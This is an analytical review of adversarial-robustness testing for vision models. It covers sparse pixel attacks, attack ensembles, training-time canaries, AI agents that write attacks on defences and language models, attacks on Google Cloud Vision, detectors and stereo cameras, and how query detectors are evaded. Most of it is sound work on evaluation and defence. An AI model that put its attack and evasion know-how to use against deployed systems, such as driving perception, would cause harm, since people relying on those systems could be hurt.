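Limited computing power already affects how thoroughly researchers test their models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer meant to make adversarially trained classifiers harder to fool. Wang tested it under l-infinity limits with a single consumer graphics card. To save computation, Wang attacked only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, gave each gradient attack 40 steps instead of the usual 100, and left out one of the standard attacks. The reported accuracies were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

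Wang argues that the comparisons are still fair because every model got the same shortened test, but that holds only if the test is equally weak on all of them. By Wang's account, the new layer makes gradients less useful to an attacker, so the shortened test may be weaker on models with that layer than on the original models. On CIFAR-10 the claimed gains are 1.6 to 5.6 points, too large for a half-point error to explain. On CIFAR-100 they are only 0.8 and 0.4 points for two of the three models, and a 0.4-point gain on 2,500 images is ten images. Wang took the 40 steps from an earlier paper on scaling up adversarial training, so the shortcut isn't limited to people with one graphics card.

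### What a full test costs

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports running times for sparse attacks on one L40, a data-centre graphics card. GRS, which uses the gradient to propose pixel changes and the margin to decide whether to accept them, took between 138 and 166 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three attacks in the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble together took between 527 and 699 seconds.

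A developer who wants to test ten releases of a model on all 10,000 test images at five pixel budgets would have to run 500 batches of 1,000 attacks. GRS would need about 19 to 23 hours, and the ensemble's members would need 73 to 97. At a hypothetical $1 per hour for the card, both would cost less than $100, so the developer mainly saves time. Testing one release takes about two hours instead of seven to ten, which means the result can be ready before anyone has to decide whether to ship.

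The real gap is probably smaller, because the ensemble's time is based on every member attacking every image, whereas the official version skips images that an earlier member has already broken. The first member still has to attack every image, and one sparse-PGD run takes about as long as GRS. The ensemble therefore takes between about the same time as GRS and five times as long.

Both estimates are also too low for a robust model. Images that the attack fails to break take the most computing time, and the estimates come from timings on three models where GRS broke 94% to 95% of images. An auditor can get the safest estimate by timing a trial batch at the smallest pixel budget, where the attack fails most often.

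### More images or more attempts?

One use for the saved time is to test more images. Any sample of images may happen to be easier or harder than average, and the margin of error measures how much this is likely to matter. If a model keeps a robust accuracy of p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Robust accuracy | 1,000 images | 2,500 images | 10,000 images |
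|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.4 points | ±0.9 | ±0.4 |
| 35% | ±3.0 points | ±1.9 | ±0.9 |
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±2.0 | ±1.0 |

With 1,000 images, an auditor can't tell a model at 35% from one at 37%. Using ten times as many images shrinks the margin of error by about two thirds, and the auditor can start to detect the difference.

Testing both models on the same images also helps, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. A lead of ten images, like the smallest gain in Wang's paper, would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on no more than about 20. With 20 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 100 images and split them 55 to 45, the same lead could easily be due to chance.

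An auditor cannot correct for a weak attack by testing more images. Sparse-PGD overstates the robust accuracy of sTRADES, a model trained against it, by more than 20 percentage points. Running it on ten times as many images would make the estimate more precise but would not remove that overstatement.

An auditor can instead attack the same images again from a different random start. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests this with an earlier version of GRS that is about equally strong on CIFAR-10. A second run lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points in 12 of the 13 settings. On sTRADES, for example, it fell from 58.0% to 55.8%. In the thirteenth setting, the first run had left only 0.1% of images unbroken.

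Two runs of GRS did about as well as one run combined with the whole ensemble, and used 6 forward-pass units per step instead of up to 10. The two runs left a smaller share of images unbroken in six settings, a larger share in six and the same share in one. The largest difference was on a ResNet-18 trained against l2 attacks, where the combination left 3.9% and the two runs left 5.1%. That difference is a reason to keep a different kind of attack in the test even when repeating one attack takes less compute, because a second run of GRS will probably share any systematic weakness of the first.

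If an auditor has tested only 1,000 images, it makes sense to add more before running the attack a second time, because the margin of error can be three percentage points. Once the auditor has used the whole test set, the margin is at most one point, and a second run is likely to change the result by more than that.

Testing every release increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten releases at five budgets make 50 comparisons with an older version. If nothing has changed and the auditor flags any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, the auditor can expect two or three false alarms. A flagged release therefore needs a second test on fresh images before anyone blames the new code.

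### What a curve can reveal

An auditor can also use the time saved to test more pixel budgets and plot a robustness curve. The table below gives three curves for sAT, another CIFAR-10 model trained against sparse-PGD. The sparse-PGD row uses the stronger of its two variants at each budget, and the last row uses the earlier version of GRS. The 20-pixel results come from 2,000 images and the rest from 1,000.

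| Attack | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | 80.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| GRS, earlier version | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

An auditor with only sparse-PGD could have seen from the top row that something was wrong, because allowing the attack six times as many pixels improved its result by only eight points. With enough pixels, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, so true accuracy under attack must eventually fall as the budget grows. If measured accuracy barely changes, that suggests the attack can't use the extra pixels. An auditor who tested only one budget would have seen a plausible number and no sign of this problem.

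If an auditor tests only one pixel budget, the choice of budget can also decide the verdict. Against the same version of GRS, one CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks has 45.2% robust accuracy at 5 pixels and 0.4% at 30, so the auditor could honestly report that it is fairly robust or that it is useless.

### Adversarial Frontiers

An attack with a fixed budget needs a separate run for each point on a robustness curve. An attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, such as sigma-zero, gives the whole curve in one run. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build a complete testing method on such attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

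In this example with invented numbers, two attacks each search for the smallest change that fools a model on four images that it labels correctly when unaltered.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

For each budget, the robustness curve gives the share of images that need a change larger than the budget. At a budget of 5, attack A gives 75%, because three of its four numbers are above 5. The last column gives 50%. Scionis and colleagues call the curve from that column the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve the pool of attacks can produce, because it uses the best result on each image.

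They then score each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier. The frontier in the example reaches zero at a budget of 8, so only the area under the curves up to 8 counts. For the frontier that area is 5, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8. For attack A it is 5.5, because its result of 12 counts as 8. If c is the accuracy before any attack and e is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, the attack optimality index is

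(c × e − area under the attack's curve) / (c × e − area under the frontier).

Attack A scores (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or 83%, and Attack B scores 58%. Together they score 100%, so a weaker attack can still be worth running if it does well on the images where the stronger one does badly.

Running a full pool takes too long for everyday use. Each attack in the study can start from the original image or from five random points, and can also aim at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. With three basic sparse methods, that makes 45 runs per image. Each run can take up to 1,000 queries, where Scionis and colleagues count a forward pass and a backward pass as one query each, so the full pool would take up to 45,000 queries per image.

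Scionis and colleagues solve this by allocating a smaller budget greedily. The procedure starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it calculates how much the average index would rise per extra query if one attack got a few hundred more, then makes the addition with the highest rate. For example, it would choose a rise of 2 points for 100 queries over a rise of 3 points for 300. It stops when the budget runs out or no addition would raise the index. They did this for totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an auditor can start small and continue the same run later.

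They chose the allocations on 17 models and then tested them on 13 others, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. The average index on the new models was within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17, so the allocations weren't tuned only to the first group. They also compared the new ensembles with AutoAttack, the usual ensemble for limits other than l0. At 12,000 queries, the new ensembles' index was at least as high as AutoAttack's on all 13 models under l1, 12 under l2 and 10 under l-infinity.

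The new ensembles had a smaller advantage at the single budgets for which people normally use AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under l2 and 10 under l1, but only 5 under l-infinity, where AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack also used far fewer queries on weak models, sometimes about 200 per image.

Comparing models on whole curves of robust accuracy, rather than at a single attack budget, can change which one looks best. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models at different l2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under l-infinity. One CIFAR-10 model keeps about 70% robust accuracy at the standard l2 limit, while another keeps about 59%. Their curves cross beyond that limit, and the second model comes out slightly ahead over the full range.

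Models can be ranked by a single score based on a defence frontier, which records the largest change to each image that any model in the set can withstand. A model's score is the area under its own curve as a share of the area under the frontier. The auditor doesn't have to choose a budget to use this score, but it gives robustness at every budget equal weight. For someone worried about three dead pixels in a camera, robustness at 100 pixels matters little, so the curve is more useful than the score.

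### A shortcut for rejecting weak models

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. More queries can only lower a model's measured robustness curve. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, it will still be below after 12,000, so the auditor can stop testing the new model after a third of the queries.

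The shortcut is safe only if the old model's curve is accurate, since that curve is also an upper bound. Suppose an auditor had measured sAT with sparse-PGD at 20 pixels and found 75.0% robust accuracy. sTRADES, which scores 58.0% under GRS, would then look clearly worse. But sAT scores only 34.8% under GRS, so the auditor would have rejected the better model because the earlier test overestimated sAT's robustness. Before using an old result as the bar for new models, it is worth attacking the old model again with the best current attacks.

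### Is the frontier close to the worst case for sparse attacks?

For l0 limits, where AutoAttack offers no comparison, Scionis and colleagues report an index of 98.1% to 99.8% on the 13 new models and conclude that their ensembles reach the frontier reliably. The index only compares an ensemble with its own pool, so it doesn't measure how close the frontier is to the worst case.

In the example above, attacks A and B together score 100%. Suppose an attack outside the pool could fool the model with changes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Once that attack joins the pool, the frontier drops, and the score for A and B together falls to 33%, even though neither attack has changed.

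The l0 pool has three methods: sigma-zero, FMN and PDPGD. All three follow gradients, and the pool includes no random search. Sigma-zero gets between 71% and 80% of the queries, depending on the total number of queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found sigma-zero weak on many of the CIFAR-10 models it tested, including two that Scionis and colleagues also used.

| Model, 20 pixels | Sigma-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
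|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 78.4% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 85.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Those numbers overstate the problem for *Adversarial Frontiers*. Sigma-zero counts colour values, but the test in the table counted pixels, so changing one colour value in each of 24 pixels would be a good result for sigma-zero but would fail the test. Sigma-zero also had only one long run in the table, whereas the 12,000-query ensemble divides 8,500 queries among many short runs with new starting points and target labels. Restarts helped GRS, and they may help sigma-zero more.

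Sigma-zero also does much better on some ImageNet models. At 50 pixels it was about as strong as GRS on two ResNet-50 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, leaving 8.1% and 6.9% of images unbroken, compared with 7.7% and 6.7% for GRS. On networks like these, the frontier may well be close to the best current attacks can do.

There is more reason for doubt on sAT and sTRADES, because their gradients point to the wrong pixels and restarting an attack doesn't correct that. The study's results also hint at a problem on these two models. With 4,000 queries, the l0 ensemble had an index of 91.1% on sAT and 92.5% on sTRADES, against at least 95.8% on every other model. Extra queries kept finding smaller changes for longer on these two models than on the others, and that could continue beyond the pool.

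This affects the ranking because sTRADES comes first among the CIFAR-10 models under l0, with a score of 72.2%. The runner-up, trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together, scores 64.6%. sTRADES may belong in first place, since it also kept the most robust accuracy of any model in the GRS tests, though those tests didn't include the runner-up. The size of its lead is harder to trust. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of gradient attacks doesn't faithfully test models with misleading gradients, and say that others can add attacks that don't use gradients.

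An auditor would have time to add GRS or Sparse-RS to the pool of attacks. Both work with a fixed budget, but the auditor can find the smallest budget at which they succeed by repeatedly halving the search range, starting with 64 pixels, then trying 32 if the attack succeeds or 96 if it fails. Seven runs are enough to search from 1 to 128 pixels. At the speeds measured on the L40, they would take 16 to 19 minutes per 1,000 images with GRS, and longer for a robust model. The auditor would also have to count changed pixels for every attack in the pool, or adapt GRS to change single colour values.

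The same study shows that a model can be robust to sparse attacks but not to other kinds. At the standard limits for CIFAR-10, sTRADES keeps 7.4% robust accuracy under l2, 0.3% under l1 and none under l-infinity. The model that ranks first under l-infinity is 13th of 20 under l0. If an auditor has time for only one more test, one that uses a different kind of limit will often reveal more than another sparse attack.

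### Canaries planted in the training data

The tests so far attack a finished model on ordinary images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant the test cases before training. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors add unusual records, called canaries, to the training data and check whether the model leaks them.

Here a canary is a training image with a deliberately wrong label. The auditor first trains a reference model on the original data. For each image x, the auditor takes the margin m(x) between the true class and the runner-up, and estimates how low an attack could push it:

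score = m(x) − ε × (sum of the sizes of all entries in the margin's gradient),

where ε is the l-infinity limit. If the margin is 1.3, the gradient entries add up to 60 and ε is 8/255, the score is about −0.6, so an attack would probably succeed. The auditor picks the 1% of images with the lowest scores, 500 in the case of CIFAR-10, and gives each the label of its runner-up class. After training a new model on the altered data, the auditor checks which canaries the model gives their wrong labels and tries to bring those back to their true labels with a small change.

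Jung and Szyller tried this on three kinds of adversarial training, including MART, which puts more weight on images the model gets wrong.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries with the wrong label | Share of those brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

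They conclude that the canaries expose failures that ordinary tests miss. With standard adversarial training, 61% of the mislabelled canaries came back with half the allowed change. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave similar results.

The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% is less alarming than it looks, because the two attacks do different things. An ordinary attack has to make the model call a truck a ship. The canary attack starts from a truck that the model already calls a ship and pushes it back towards the correct label. Jung and Szyller's control supports this reading. They matched the canaries with 500 unaltered training images of the same classes and similar scores. The model gave 23.8% of these the runner-up label before any attack, and the attack restored the correct label for 99.2% of those misclassified images, with smaller changes than the canaries needed. The correct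 label is normally easy to recover for images like these, and the canaries mainly make such misclassifications more common.

The differences between the defences also depend on which canaries are counted. The last column counts only those that took on the wrong label, which was nearly all of them for TRADES and two thirds for standard training. As a share of all the canaries planted, the attack brought back 61% for standard training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES, so TRADES no longer looks much better than standard training.

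The method may be more useful for certified defences, where a single counterexample within the guaranteed range would expose a fault. Jung and Szyller tested two such defences and found no counterexamples. The canaries had much smaller guarantees than ordinary images. Under randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the average guaranteed l2 distance was 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary images. Some gap is unsurprising, because the canaries were chosen for being close to a boundary and then given the wrong label.

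Faster attacks barely shorten this audit, because training takes most of the time. Attacking 500 canaries at eight limits took under a minute, but one run of standard adversarial training took about 82 minutes on a GH200, a high-end graphics processor, and one run of TRADES took nearly four hours. The audit needs two training runs, one for the reference model and one for the model with canaries. It also needs the training data and code, so an outside auditor can't do it without the developer's help. Because the audit tests a retrained copy, the auditor learns more about the training method than about the model in use.

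Jung and Szyller used l-infinity and l2 limits. For a sparse version, the score could add up the predicted effects of the k most damaging pixels instead of using the whole gradient. This might make the selection less reliable, because gradients predict the effect of a full pixel change poorly. An auditor could avoid the prediction by running GRS briefly on each image and picking those it breaks with very few pixels. At the measured speeds, this would take a little over two hours on an L40 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

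### AI agents that write attacks

A ready-made attack can fail because a defence has an unusual feature, such as a step that blocks gradients. Until recently, an expert had to read the paper on the defence, find the feature and write an attack to get around it. AI agents can now do some of this work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can break defences against adversarial images. The agent receives a defence's code and a description, usually the paper that introduced the defence, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images the defence gets wrong. The test includes 51 real implementations, taken from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to evaluate defences.

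An auditor can spend a lot of time getting defences to run before attacking them. To assemble the collection, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code, but could get only 46 to run. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of work because of outdated software or missing instructions.

In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones, where the best agent broke 21%. The version published later in 2025 reports 30% on the real defences for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined, with 87% on the simplified ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so agents built on current models can probably break more.

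Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues think this mattered little, because giving an agent the paper that described the attack didn't raise its success rate much. But those models were too weak to make good use of the paper. A stronger agent might do well on an old defence partly by remembering how someone else broke it, so a defence published after the model was trained is a better test.

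An auditor can use the agent's results without trusting the agent, since a short program can check the altered images. If the agent's attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, as with any other attack.

Agents can also look for better general methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents given a library of more than 30 earlier attacks and an automatic score devised new attacks that beat both the originals and tuned versions of them, including on models the agents hadn't worked with. Those attacks were against language models, but the agents relied on a score that a program can compute within a fixed amount of computing time, and robust accuracy at a given pixel budget is also such a score.

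The speed of an attack then limits how many ideas an agent can try. At the L40 timings, one card could test 520 to 626 variants of GRS a day on 1,000 images each, or 123 to 163 variants of an ensemble that runs all its members in full. After hundreds of attempts on the same images, the best score will be partly due to luck. An auditor who lets an agent design the attack therefore needs to choose the variant on one set of images and measure its strength on another, as was done with the settings of GRS.

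## Do few-pixel attacks work on vision systems in use?

Most of the attacks described so far ran on models that the researchers controlled. Vo and colleagues also tried BruSLeAttack, their score-based attack, on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels customers' images. They attacked ten images, and the service gave each one the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

### The Google Cloud Vision test

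The service returns less information than a research model does. It gives a list of labels whose length depends on the image, with scores that are neither logits nor softmax probabilities. Vo and colleagues therefore used only the gap between the top label's score and the target label's score. The attack shrinks this gap until the target label ranks first.

Each attack could change about 250 pixels, or 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, and could use up to 5,000 queries.

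| Original label | Target label | BruSLeAttack queries | Sparse-RS queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Yellow pepper | 99 | 211 |
| Fire truck | Window | 328 | 395 |
| Mushroom | Landscape | 490 | Failed |
| Yellow lady's slipper | Flowering plant | 899 | 988 |
| Building | Gas | 983 | Failed |
| Car | Window | 1,800 | 4,660 |
| Vehicle | Window | 1,830 | 3,300 |
| Stop sign | Material property | 2,770 | Failed |
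| Watch | Jewellery | 2,900 | Failed |
| Reflex camera | Circle | 3,800 | Failed |

The text of the paper says that Sparse-RS failed on four images, but its tables show five failures, including the stop sign.

Ten images are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as 69%. The comparison between the attacks is more reliable, because BruSLeAttack needed fewer queries on every image. If the two were equally fast, one of them would need fewer queries on all ten images about once in 500 times. On the five images where both succeeded, BruSLeAttack used about half as many queries in total, although it used only 9% fewer on the lady's slipper and 17% fewer on the fire truck.

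Some of the labels counted as wrong are correct or arguably correct. A yellow lady's slipper is an orchid, so "flowering plant" is correct, and many people would call a watch jewellery. The attack needs a score for its target label, so the attacker probably has to pick one that the service already lists for that image, which rules out many of the mistakes an attacker might want. A customer who reads the whole list may still find the right label lower down.

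BruSLeAttack used about 15,900 queries for the ten images, or roughly 1,600 each. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $1 per thousand queries, attacking an image would cost $1.60 on average and $3.80 at most (for the camera), too little to deter anyone with a real motive.

The paper appeared in 2024, and a provider can replace the model behind a service or change the scores it returns at any time. The test is good evidence that the service was vulnerable then, but weak evidence that it still is.

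### Detectors and segmentation models

A car or a security camera has to locate objects as well as name them. An object detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A segmentation model labels every pixel in the image as road, person, sky and so on.

*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) introduced RFPAR, a sparse attack that works on object detectors and needs their confidence scores. A small neural network, the agent, takes the image as input and selects a few pixels to change to extreme colours. The attack queries the detector with the changed image and calculates a reward for the agent. The reward is the total fall in confidence over all objects, plus one for every object that disappears, meaning that its confidence drops to 0.5 or less. If a car falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and a cyclist from 0.7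 to 0.4, the reward is 0.3 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.6.

The agent learns from these rewards while the attack stores the best image found so far. When the rewards stop improving, the attack replaces the agent with a new one, which starts from the stored image and alters more pixels. Song and colleagues found that starting afresh works better because an agent that has settled on one weakness explores the changed image poorly.

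On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, RFPAR degraded the performance of the widely used YOLOv8 detector about as much as the best earlier query attack, with 52.8% fewer queries. On Argoverse, a set of driving images, it made YOLOv8 miss more than 90% of the objects it had detected by changing about 0.1% of the pixels, which is still about 2,300 pixels in each 1,920 × 1,200 frame.

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes an attack that needs less access, using only the position and label of each bounding box. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce a detection, and alters only those. The attack matched or outperformed other black-box methods.

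*SegPAR*, from the group behind RFPAR, adapts that attack to segmentation models that return only labels. RFPAR tends to concentrate its queries on a few large or easy regions, so SegPAR divides the image by class and gives the agent a separate crop for each class, such as road, people or signs. In each crop, the agent may change only pixels that the model assigned to that class.

The other change is to the reward. SegPAR compares each pixel's label with the model's original prediction, so a step that produces 100 new errors and undoes 300 old ones counts as −200. Without scores, the obvious reward is the number of pixels whose label changed since the last step. That reward would count all 400 changes in favour of the step, and the agent would learn to repeat it even though it made the attack worse.

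The researchers measured the damage in mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 1. The table gives results for 100 images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, with up to 1,000 queries per image. The RFPAR column shows results for a version adapted to work without scores.

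| Model | Before attack | RFPAR | SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (convolutional) | 0.793 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 3.5% |
| DeepLabV3 (convolutional) | 0.798 | 0.176 | 0.101 | 3.3% |
| PSPNet with adversarial training | 0.677 | 0.450 | 0.384 | 4.5% |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 0.802 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 4.0% |
| SETR (transformer) | 0.780 | 0.527 | 0.481 | 3.9% |

SegPAR almost destroyed the output of the ordinary convolutional networks, and the scores for traffic signs, traffic lights and people fell sharply within about 200 queries. The transformers were more robust, as in the classification tests. Adversarial training helped a lot on Cityscapes but much less on VOC2012, a set of lower-resolution images of everyday objects, where one adversarially trained DeepLabV3 kept an mIoU of 0.326, compared with 0.238 for the ordinary version.

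Dividing the image by class seems to matter more than the new reward on street scenes. Sparse-RS lowered PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 0.153 without the new reward and to 0.139 with it. SegPAR lowered it to 0.057 while altering fewer pixels.

Changing 3.5% of the pixels is hardly a few-pixel attack, since that is about 74,000 pixels at Cityscapes' full size of 2,048 × 1,024. The attacks on detectors and segmentation models also ran on public models and digital images. An attacker wouldn't get 1,000 attempts at the same frame on a real car, so they would have to prepare the attack on a copy of the car's model, or on a similar one, and then get the altered pixels into the car's camera.

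### From a file to a camera

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel in it, but one who can only change what a camera sees has much less control. The lens blurs fine detail, the sensor estimates part of each pixel's colour from its neighbours, and software then resizes and compresses the image.

Resizing alone can ruin an attack that changes scattered pixels. Suppose a system shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 by averaging each block of 3 × 3 pixels. A single white pixel on a black background is reduced to 11% of its brightness, while a white square of 30 × 30 pixels, lined up with the blocks, becomes a 10 × 10 square at full brightness. The camera or the target will usually also be moving, so a pattern that depends on exact positions would have to work again in every frame.

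Physical attacks therefore use patches, which are compact enough for a camera to record. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin, 2024) treats a patch attack as a sparse attack whose altered pixels must form blocks of a given shape. An attacker with a budget of 224 pixels, for example, can place 56 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. The method starts with a change to the whole image and trims it in stages, so it can choose the positions and colours of many blocks together.

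The tests used digital ImageNet images. A white 2 × 2 block would keep at most 44% of its brightness after the resizing above, so a real patch needs to be larger. Training against scattered pixels may not help much, since it gave the sAT model for ImageNet-100 far less protection against square patches.

### Stripes that change the distance

The strongest recent physical result involves stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two images taken side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by d pixels is at a distance of

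Z = f × B / d.

The system must match each point in the left-hand image to a point in the right-hand one. On a repeating pattern, several points match about equally well. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the images. If stripes on it repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 25 and 35 pixels match almost as well, which would put the object 12 or 8.6 metres away.

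Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a system that combines stereo cameras with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. In a simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

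The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's news article about the study, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The tests with a real vehicle took place at the university's controlled test site.

This attack exploits the way stereo cameras sample and match images, so it also works on algorithms that involve no machine learning. It is not a sparse attack, because it has no pixel budget and the attacker doesn't need to search for the pixels that matter to a particular model.

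Earlier work suggests that only some repeating patterns work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern gave an estimated depth of 7.1 metres, close to the true depth of 7. The two studies used different patterns and set-ups, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, so the attack's success may depend on the spacing of the pattern as the camera records it.

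*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes another physical test that used repeated blocks. A ground vehicle with two industrial cameras drove towards a patch and stopped two metres away, recording about 144 pairs of images per run. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers had to estimate the true distances from the images too, which makes the test weaker evidence than one with an independent depth sensor.

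### Noise and query limits

A company can protect a service by disrupting the attacker's search or trying to detect it, without retraining the model. Such a defence may stop existing attacks but fail against an attacker who knows how it works, so the two cases need separate tests.

Random Noise Defense made BruSLeAttack much less effective in tests, but Vo and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to the noise. An attacker who knew about the noise could send each image several times and average the scores. Averaging four scores halves the noise, but a limit of 5,000 queries then allows only 1,250 steps. The defence would probably still slow the adapted attack, but the tests didn't measure by how much.

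Query limits give less protection as attacks get faster. Judging by the counts for Google Cloud Vision, BruSLeAttack would have succeeded on five of the ten images under a limit of 1,000 queries per image, and Sparse-RS on three. Under a limit of 500, BruSLeAttack would have succeeded on three and Sparse-RS on two. An attacker who doesn't care which image is misclassified can try many and keep those where the attack works within the limit. An attacker with several accounts can also get around a per-account limit, so the provider has to recognise related queries even when they come from different accounts.

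### Spotting repeated queries

Some detectors store past queries and look for similar images. One, AdvQDet, turns each image into a list of numbers and compares it with the stored lists. If two lists are too similar, it repeats its earlier answer, so the attacker gains nothing from the new query. Sparse attacks should be easy to detect this way because their queries are so alike.

AdvQDet needs about 95 GB to store its record of past queries for a million users with 100 queries each. Another detector, QPA, clears its record every 24 hours, so an attacker willing to wait can continue each day with no earlier queries on record.

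The developers of AdvQDet, QPA and a third detector, GWAD, reported that a strong attack designed to evade such systems never succeeded against theirs. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that attacks could beat all three. Their attack, designed with these detectors in mind, succeeded against AdvQDet on 39% of images at the limit its developers used and on 75.5% at a looser one, with up to 22 restarts. Adding random changes to the input, such as cropping, reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

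How well GWAD works depends heavily on the attack. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that an extended version, GWAD+, detected three query attacks on CIFAR-10 about 99% of the time, even when the attacker mixed in harmless images to hide the pattern. Ali and colleagues then found that ordinary GWAD was vulnerable under l-infinity limits, which its developers hadn't tested.

None of the attacks in these comparisons was sparse. The results show that an informed attacker can evade this kind of detector, but doing so with a sparse attack might be harder or easier.

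### Statistical detection

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual batches of images instead of similar pairs. It compares a batch of recent queries with a set of normal images, using the features the classifier computes just before its final layer. It measures how widely the features are spread and how much they move when it adds a little random noise to the images. Adversarial examples tend to look abnormal on both measures.

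To set the alarm threshold, the detector pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and records the difference that arises by chance each time. It raises the alarm only if the real difference is larger than 95% of these chance differences, so a normal batch causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

The detector caught essentially every batch of images altered by sparse-PGD when the attack could change between 10 and 100 pixels. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to fool both it and the classifier. The detector still caught 81.8% of batches of ten images and 99.8% of batches of twenty. However, that attack made small changes to every pixel, so they did not test a sparse attack by someone who knew about the detector.

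Detection is much harder when most of the queries are innocent. In batches of 50 containing images from an ordinary dense attack, the detector's success fell as follows:

| Adversarial share of the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 35.0% |
| 0% (false alarms) | 3.8% |

Detection improves with larger batches. In a separate test with a stronger attack and 10% adversarial images, it rose from 65.0% with 50 images to 96.1% with 1,000. But Zhou and colleagues calculate that detection needs about four times as much data when the adversarial share is halved, and every method they tried did poorly at shares of 1% to 2%. An attacker who prepares an image on another model and submits it once would almost certainly go undetected.

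The false alarms could also be a burden. A service that checks a million images a day in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests a day, and a 5% false-alarm rate would mean up to 1,000 false alarms. A harmless change in the images customers send can set off the detector too. Zhou and colleagues intend an alarm to trigger further checks, which is more realistic than blocking customers because of one test.

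### Would a real attacker bother?

The security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese and others object that real attackers seldom use methods like these. Most people who want to defeat a vision system have easier options. They can crop or blur a banned picture to get it past a filter, or try a different picture, and they can cover a sign to stop a car from reading it. The stereo study partly supports this objection, since a projected pattern produced a more alarming result on real equipment than any search for individual pixels has.

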